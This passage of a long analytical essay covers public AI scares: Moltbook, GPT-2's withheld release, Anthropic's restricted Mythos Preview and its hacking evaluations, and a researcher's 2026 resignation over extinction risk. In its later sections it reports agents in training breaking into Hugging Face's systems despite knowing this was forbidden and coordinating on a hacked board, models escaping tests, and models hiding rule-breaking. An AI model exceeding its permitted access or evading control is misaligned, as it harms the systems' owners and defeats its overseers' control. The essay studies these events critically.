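People with technical knowledge were also the quickest to correct the press. Batra replied on the day the Facebook story peaked, and Stewart checked the Moltbook screenshots within about a day of Karpathy's post. Both had an advantage over most reporters because Batra had worked on the experiment and Stewart knew to look for the original posts and the people behind the accounts. The basilisk took much longer to correct because the people best placed to explain it were banned from doing so on LessWrong.

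Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw each scare and how many saw its correction. Moltbook's correction probably reached the most people. 9to5Mac showed that X had attached a community note, a correction written by users, to at least one viral post, so people could see the claim and the correction together. Fortune, Live Science and Reason had all reported Stewart's findings by 3 February. In March, Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) repeated the judgement that the site was "more puppetry than autonomy". By then, someone who had missed the original scare could easily have made the opposite mistake of thinking that people had written everything on Moltbook and there was nothing to worry about.

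## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software largely by itself. The company said it would share the model only with selected organisations, because attackers could use it to break into computers. The model could find far subtler flaws, in far better software, than the hole in Moltbook's database that Wiz had reported two months earlier, which anyone who looked could have found.

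The next day, Hacker News user surprisetalk posted an old Slate article about a similar claim, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. The year, which the site customarily adds to old links, revealed the joke, though JumpCrisscross had "a minor conniption" before noticing it.

The surviving comments come from the thread's first hundred minutes. There are 27 top-level comments, excluding one that was blank and three that were flagged or dead. They divide roughly as follows.

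| Position | Comments |
|---|---|
| The warnings are marketing, exaggeration or a commercial pretext | 8 |
| The warnings were reasonable, at least in part | 5 |
| Neither | 14 |

Three of the eight critics called the warnings marketing or public relations, and three more said AI companies exaggerate. One of these, SilverSlash, loved OpenAI's coding agent but had just wasted a day asking several leading models to fix a simple bug before fixing it by hand in about 20 minutes. The other two, bertmuthalaly and buremba, suspected that talk of danger gives a company an excuse to keep a valuable model to itself until a competitor catches up.

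Among the defenders, jjcm, who had read Anthropic's whole report on Mythos that day, thought both companies were right to pause. SpicyLemonZest pointed out that the experts in the old article disagreed about withholding GPT-2 but agreed that the risks were real. Most of the other commenters reminisced or joked. One commenter outside the defenders, apical_dendrite, could not understand how someone could think a product dangerous enough to lock away and still rush to build it for profit.

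### What OpenAI feared in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The company published a paper, some code and a version about 8 percent of the full size. It held back the full model because people might use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

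OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, such as spam and fake news. Its reasons included neither extinction nor a model escaping control, so people who retell the story as an early false alarm about AI ending the world are wrong. OpenAI was also less certain than the headlines suggested. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Many machine-learning researchers instead thought OpenAI was trying to create hype. On r/MachineLearning, users suggested that the company rename itself ClosedAI. One asked whether to publish a model that reads handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise, or keep it secret for fear of malicious use.

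The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) examined the decision in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He agreed with the researchers that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months earlier. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he thought that showing something can be done is often the hardest step in developing a technology.

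Howard also estimated how much protection secrecy would give. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips, so it might need 80 chips for a month. Renting ten servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost about $53,000, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead spend about $20,000 on eight chips and a machine to put them in. Secrecy would therefore give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, but it would stop many of the small groups that might build defences without stopping a foreign government that wanted to swing an election. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. By 2023, when governments were discussing licences for AI, he firmly supported openness.

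The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side. In *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons from deceptive ones such as photo editing, which do less harm when people know about them. He argued that Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew it was possible, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to see what GPT-2 could do. He also doubted that it could do much harm, since its writing was inconsistent. In one sample, it gave unicorns one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. If OpenAI still wanted a delay, he suggested that it commit to a release date.

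Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the comparison with Photoshop fails because people mostly tell one another about the world in words and use pictures to back them up. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Nearly identical wording had exposed fake comments supporting the repeal of American net-neutrality rules, but a language model could write each one differently.

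Zelikman also disputed the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special. He reported that it had a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the next word after a long passage, compared with 99 for the previous best system. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better, and people score about 1 or 2. He conceded that governments and large companies could build their own version, but he thought it wise to practise on a case where the stakes were fairly low, while "we're not talking about Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he also defended the drama, arguing that a flat refusal to publish would make lawmakers pay attention.

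OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then other people had rebuilt it. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then talked to the company and other researchers and kept it private. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, published an open version. Cohen argued that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output.

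MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI said that August it had found no attempts at malicious use. But researchers at Cornell found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as they did articles from the New York Times. On Hacker News in 2026, cinkhangin thought OpenAI had been right "unintentionally", given how much low-quality content there now is. Much better models wrote most of the AI-generated share of that content, so it vindicates the worry about language models in general more than the decision about GPT-2.

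Oren Etzioni, who had run the 2016 poll of AAAI fellows, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to such criticism by saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and had to create them. Two years later Clark and Dario Amodei, who had also worked on GPT-2, helped to found Anthropic.

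### Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

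Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important programs, so that they could repair their software first. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class widely, once it had better safeguards.

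As with GPT-2, the company's stated reason was misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and faults, said that Anthropic had restricted the model largely because of its hacking skills, and that the company's policy on catastrophic risks had not required this. Anthropic judged those risks to be low, and put the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In a warning about later models, the report also called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course to build superhuman systems without stronger safety measures.

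Some readers blurred the two. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that "superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated", though he added "at least in this area". Criti-hype is criticism that repeats a seller's exaggerations, so a column like Friedman's qualifies only if Anthropic was exaggerating. People argued for months about whether it was.

### The sceptics and curl

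In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest early case that Mythos was just hype. He pointed out that Anthropic had said much the same about its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had found over 500 serious flaws. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6. Newport called this solid incremental progress.

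The same CyberGym scores look more impressive as failure rates. Mythos failed on 16.9 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.6 on 33.4 percent, about twice as many. With a later Opus 4.6 score of 74 percent, the drop in failures would be about a third instead of half. Both ways of describing the scores are fair, but neither is much evidence of what an attacker could do with the model.

Newport also relied on an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which small, cheap models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. A reader replied in the comments that AISLE had shown each model the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. AISLE itself had called its results an upper bound. It argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search automatically, but had not shown this in the experiment. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted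 the experiment twice, once directly and once through a post about it by the head of another AI company. AISLE sells its own AI tools for finding flaws, so it had a commercial reason to say that nobody needs Mythos.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted an expert who said the announcement "smells overhyped", mainly because outsiders could not try the model. Marcus added that AI doesn't need to match human intelligence to do harm.

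The sceptics' best evidence came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code by someone with access to Mythos. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had expected a long list. The report contained five "confirmed" security flaws, and after a few hours his team agreed with one of them, which they rated low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The model also found about twenty other bugs and explained them well.

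Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He also stressed that curl was only one program, that modern AI tools find far more flaws than older software did, and that projects which don't use them leave an opening for attackers. People who quoted him often left out these points.

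Mythos found little in curl, but later discoveries make it hard to believe that little was left to find. The next release fixed 18 security flaws, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026), and AISLE's tools had found several of them. In October the project prepared to fix 22 more. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated one of these "high", a grade he had given only twice since 2021. Some of the flaws may have been newer than the May scan, and a longer scan might have caught more of the old ones, but Mythos clearly did not find everything that was there.

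In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 more supposed vulnerabilities. (Anthropic does not seem to disclose which model the service uses.) According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities, and admitted that his team had recently raised its own threshold for what counts as one. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. AI did make a difference to curl's security, even if the May result suggested otherwise.

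These figures are also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's totals. In June, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Curl's developers might well have graded many of them lower. But few programs have been tested as heavily as curl, so its confirmation rate is a poor guide to the rate for other programs.

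### What independent testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on hacking exercises and published the results that April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

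AISI cautioned that its simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore showed that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to them, but did not show how it would perform against good defences.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but three completions are hard to dismiss when no earlier model had managed one.

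According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The change raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend.

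In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which usefully distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so Mythos’ lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. According to Epoch AI, some people had thought the two models equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

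The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase may reflect a more capable model, but the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use. Separating the two causes would require giving an older model the same budget and programs. Epoch AI thought that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws might lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, which saves people a lot of checking. It concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

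Programmers who read these evaluations took them seriously. Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's tests backed up Anthropic's claims. But dgavey's Hacker News thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, had only 60 points and 30 comments when archived, and its first comment listed the tests' limitations.

Some people who worry about AI also had doubts. After critics called his video about the model alarmist, Rob Wiblin was "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was about as good as expected for its size and date, but that hacking abilities had become "quite scary". An ability can become dangerous while improving at the usual speed, so Newport could be right about incremental progress and Anthropic could still be right to hold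 the model back.

### Testing the fear-marketing argument

About two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who says he has built a bomb and offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million, as quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. His comparison reversed the direction of payment, since Anthropic was giving its partners $100 million in free use, although they would have to pay once that ran out. Altman also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

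Critics had long said the same about Altman. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which discussed OpenAI, said "The paranoia is the marketing." In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" and thinks it damages the mental health of millions. The accusation usually covers warnings about both hacking and extinction.

The argument is easier to judge if one asks what ought to be true if companies warn people mainly in order to advertise.

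1. The warnings should earn the companies more than they cost.
2. The warnings should have begun when the companies had something to sell.
3. Companies should avoid warnings and precautions that hurt their business.
4. People with nothing to sell should rarely say the same things.

The announcement very probably helped Anthropic commercially. It told millions of people about an unreleased model and introduced it to many of the world's largest software buyers. Once the free use ended, those buyers would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Some critics also connected the timing with the company's planned share offering. A sceptic can fairly ask why a precaution needed a name, a website and a list of famous partners, when AISI could have published its test results and the partners could have started work quietly. Anthropic could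 answer that thousands of smaller software projects needed to hear that attackers would soon have such tools.

Hacking suits fear marketing unusually well, though, because the seller can also offer protection. Security companies have always used the fear of burglars to sell alarms. A lab that warns of extinction has no protection to sell, since no customer can buy a private defence against a superintelligence. At most, the warning suggests that the lab's models are powerful and that it is the right company to trust with them.

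AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* presents AI companies' emphasis on danger as a radically new trick, noting that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. But if stressing a product's dangers were an obvious way to sell it, the nuclear industry would probably have tried it too. Not all AI companies have tried it either. At Meta, LeCun spent years ridiculing the idea that AI could cause extinction, while the company competed with OpenAI for the same researchers and much of the same attention.

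Warnings that AI could cause human extinction predate OpenAI and products like ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had been making the argument since the early 2000s, and Bostrom's book came out in 2014, when no company was selling anything like ChatGPT. Months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post, quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also points out that the warnings came first.

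This rules out the cruder versions of the argument, in which marketing departments invented the danger, but companies may still have used an existing fear. The labs' founders may also have repeated the warnings more often and more loudly once doing so brought in money and recruits.

**Costs to the companies.** Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding Mythos. Nobody outside the company knows how much, but the amount may have been small if the model was expensive to run or computing power was short. The $100 million of free use also cost Anthropic less than that, because the figure is based on the price it would have charged. The delay was fairly short. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

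Critics can see buremba's pattern here, in which a company calls a model too dangerous to release until a competitor has one as good. GPT-2 also fits the pattern, because OpenAI released the full model after others had copied it. But once others can supply a similar model, withholding the original serves neither safety nor profit, so an honest company would also release it. OpenAI's next steps better support the suspicion that danger was a pretext. It sold access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, without publishing the model, and did not publish another language model's weights until 2025.

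Some of Anthropic's precautions and disclosures are harder to explain as advertising. Before most of its staff could use an early version of Mythos, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its own systems. Its report describes rare cases in which its models broke clear rules, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide it. This would not reassure a business customer deciding whether to give the model access to private files. Public warnings also encourage legislators to regulate the company that gives them, although the labs have lobbied against many of the resulting rules.

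Many people outside the AI companies repeat these warnings, which would be strange if the warnings were mainly advertising. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began warning the public. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics, and a number of less famous researchers signed the extinction statement alongside them. The warnings about hacking also come from AISI, a government body with no model to sell.

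Money isn't the only incentive. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng argues that there are incentives for doomsaying. Charities need donations, authors need readers, and a government institute that studies AI risk gets a larger budget if the risk is large. But people who play down the danger also have incentives. Ng, for example, invests in AI companies. Disqualifying every speaker who has an incentive would exclude almost everyone.

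On this evidence, fear marketing probably explains some of the style and timing of the companies' warnings and the amount of publicity they arrange, but it does not explain well why people came to believe the warnings.

### Sincere warnings that advertise

Anyone who says that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also saying that it is good at hacking, just as warning that a drug is strong enough to kill in a large dose implies that it works. The same statement can warn one audience and advertise to another. Anthropic's researchers could have been frightened by what Mythos did while their colleagues in sales were delighted, and both groups could have approved the same announcement.

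People who make the fear-marketing argument often try to show that the warnings are insincere. They ask, as apical_dendrite did, how anyone could believe these warnings and keep building. One answer is that the founders of several labs thought somebody would build the technology anyway and wanted it to be them. That reasoning may be self-serving or foolish, and it resembles the excuse Hinton consoled himself with. But people who reason this way do believe in the danger, so the fact that they keep building doesn't show that they are lying.

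Even proof of bad motives would not settle whether the warnings are true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerously good at hacking. They expect the company to announce a danger 90 percent of the time if there is one and, because announcements are good publicity, 60 percent of the time if there isn't. The announcement raises their estimate only to 27 percent. If they think the company is equally likely to announce a danger in either case, their estimate stays at 20 percent. It would fall only if they thought the company was more likely to warn when there was no danger, which few critics argue.

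An independent test can move the estimate much further. If a tester would report strong hacking skills 80 percent of the time when they exist and 10 percent when they don't, a positive report raises the estimate from 27 percent to 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why AISI's results should count for far more than anything on Anthropic's website, and why Newport was right to want independent checks before believing a company. But he also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few tests, and he based this on early outside checks such as AISLE's experiment, which is much weaker evidence than AISI's results.

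The extinction argument can't be tested on something like AISI's simulated network, because nobody has a superintelligence to test. People who distrust the labs can ignore everything they say about extinction, but they still have to answer Bostrom's argument, because he wasn't selling a model.

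## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Critics who attributed the labs' own warnings to marketing had more difficulty explaining his resignation that way. By the following week his first post had more than 170 million views on X, and television presenters were asking about human extinction.

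### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote seven posts, most of which appear in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. In them, he said that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He thought that American labs could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities.

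Coxon had moved to Anthropic for its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to a summary of his Wall Street Journal interview in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human level without government action or a joint slowdown. He had no scandal to reveal and had not seen Anthropic cut corners, but he expected competition to make companies do so later.

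Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

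Coxon described what people thought could happen by the end of the decade, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or between 4 and 5 percent by the end of 2030, though Hubinger may not expect it to be spread evenly. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told people not to worry about extinction by 2030, a prediction that would very probably come true even on Hubinger's figures. Marcus and Hubinger disagree about whether an estimate of a few percent is fair or absurd.

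The first post passed 100 million views overnight. It had 140 million about a day later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and 167 million by 12 September, according to *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026). After that it hardly grew. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and TMZ asked Matt Damon about extinction, according to Understanding AI. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

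Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar called the situation an emergency, as reported in ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026). President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. The week before, his officials had won the G20's support for guidelines that favour light regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

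Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A programmer's blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), compared the two men's proposals and found that they agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis soon backed Amodei.

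### Why this warning spread and earlier ones did not

People had been quitting AI labs over safety for years. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI too, and called the AI race "a very risky gamble", according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter got about 1 million views. Sharma was one of at least four senior people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

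Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and 170 times as many as Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives the earlier figures and doubts that Coxon's argument was new. The repost counts support this doubt. Sharma's letter had about 5,000 reposts in its first two days, or 5 for every thousand views, while Coxon's post had 164,000, or about 1 for every thousand. Sharma's rate may have been higher because most people who saw the letter already cared about AI safety, but the difference makes it hard to argue that Coxon's wording was uniquely likely to be shared.

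AI agents had given people reason to worry that summer. In July, thousands of agents that OpenAI was training broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they were not supposed to have internet access. They coordinated on a discussion board they had hacked, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from tests. By September there were news reports of AI slipping out of its developers' control, which a reader in February would have had to imagine.

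On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Some people suspected that the model had benefited from the work of two mathematicians who had consulted ChatGPT. The result made talk of superhuman systems sound less fanciful to people who followed it, but probably few of those watching CNN paid it much attention.

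Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Three organisations that track opinion found that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's letter appeared. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre in their own area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

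The polls explain the politicians' response better than they explain the views on X. A senator whose voters were already complaining about AI companies could take up Coxon's warning at little risk. But people can be angry about their electricity bills without fearing extinction, and X has users all over the world who will never live near an American data centre.

Another explanation for the post's reach is that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. paddo argues that a resignation is only one person's claim, but that this one became a disclosure once Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, endorsed it and attached a number. Hubinger replied so quickly that *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) included his reply the next morning, so the view counts cannot show how far the post would have spread without it.

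A statement from July gives a rough test of these explanations. In it, employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 had signed by one count, and more than 1,300 by another. Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division all signed, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped and most Americans disliked data centres, but the statement still had far less effect than Coxon's post, so a worried public and senior names were not enough. One difference was that Coxon and Hubinger wrote about everyone dying, while the signatories wrote about buying time to develop safeguards.

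The press also helped the post spread. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Joe Rogan's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo came out the same day. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups for help in advance, but thinks nobody involved knew how far the post would go. Embargoed interviews are a normal way to announce something, and most do not lead to 170 million views.

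Several of these causes probably combined. The summer's incidents and the anger at AI companies made readers receptive to the post, the interview helped it spread quickly at first, and Hubinger's reply gave reporters a second story. Luck probably mattered too, as it does on Hacker News. With only one case of this size, nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Cascades

Lichtenberg points out that an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

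An information cascade works differently, because people in it can be reasoning quite well. Suppose each person has some private evidence about a question, and it points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. People announce their conclusions one after another without giving their reasons. If the first two agree, the third does best to copy them, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position and copies too. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is

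$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

That is the same as for two people who happen to agree, even if a million others have joined in, because the later members of a cascade add no information. If just 101 people instead pooled their private evidence and took the majority view, they would be right about 98 percent of the time.

Zvi Mowshowitz called Coxon's case a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view privately start to admit it because others have. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 was meant to have the same effect by showing researchers that they were not alone. The term "preference cascade" fits the lab employees well, but not a television viewer who had never thought about AI and became frightened that week.

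The replies from Hubinger and Marks, who work at Anthropic, are good evidence that people who build AI fear it, because the two know what they and their colleagues think. Their replies are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. They work for the same company and have read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

The number of views is not evidence for either claim. Leike and Sharma gave similar warnings to a small fraction of the audience. Views grew 170-fold between February and September, but the facts about superintelligence can hardly have changed that much. Lichtenberg himself is mistaken when he writes that over 100 million accounts were "telling us that the window is open", because X counts each time someone sees a post, not the number of accounts, and people also look at posts they think are nonsense.

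Critics can also make the mistake of dismissing a warning because it spreads like a panic, even though it may be correct. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) lists earlier predictions that technology would end civilisation, including those about nuclear war, overpopulation and resource exhaustion, and finds that they spread in similar ways. It concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. The OECD's AI incident monitor logged Coxon's resignation in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous will count a warning as an accident.

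### How researchers and programmers responded

Lambert's essay in Interconnects was among the more careful responses from someone who trains models. He believed that Coxon sincerely held his views and that many lab employees shared them. He also took seriously the risk of cyberattacks on essential services and AI-assisted biological attacks, but he considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

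His main argument is about recursive self-improvement. He accepts that AI already helps to build AI, but expects "lossy self-improvement", in which each round yields less than enthusiasts predict. People still have to decide which projects get computing power, and models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming remain weak at other kinds of reasoning. He says the researchers who expect an intelligence explosion were right early about AI's progress, but that this does not make them right about what comes next.

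A simple sum shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI's help gives research a first boost, and each later boost is $r$ times as large as the one before. If $r$ is below 1, all the boosts together come to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the first. At $r = 0.6$ that is 2.5 times, which is a large gain but not an explosion. If $r$ is 1 or more, the boosts never die away. METR's estimate that November, from which the *AI 2027* team calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, suggests that the boosts so far have been large. It cannot show whether they will shrink, which would take several such estimates over time.

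Lambert was less convincing about the Hugging Face attack. He thought the agents were trying to finish their task by means nobody had known they could use, and called it "a huge win" that they were roughly doing what people had told them to do. A reader replied that investigators had found the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and rarely let this stop them. Nor had anyone intended them to work together. Lambert's reading counts against the idea that the agents had hostile aims of their own. But the extinction argument depends on systems pursuing a goal by means their makers would have forbidden, whether or not those systems have hostile aims.

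He also criticised the labs' culture. He and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find that people at the two labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Nathan Hamiel went further in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), calling Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributing it to the "AI psychosis factory". A Hacker News user also compared the industry to a religion, describing it as awaiting an all-powerful computer that will end suffering. Another replied that everyone at a frontier lab, Amodei included, knows the situation is frightening. The religious comparison, like Cegłowski's version in 2016, is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

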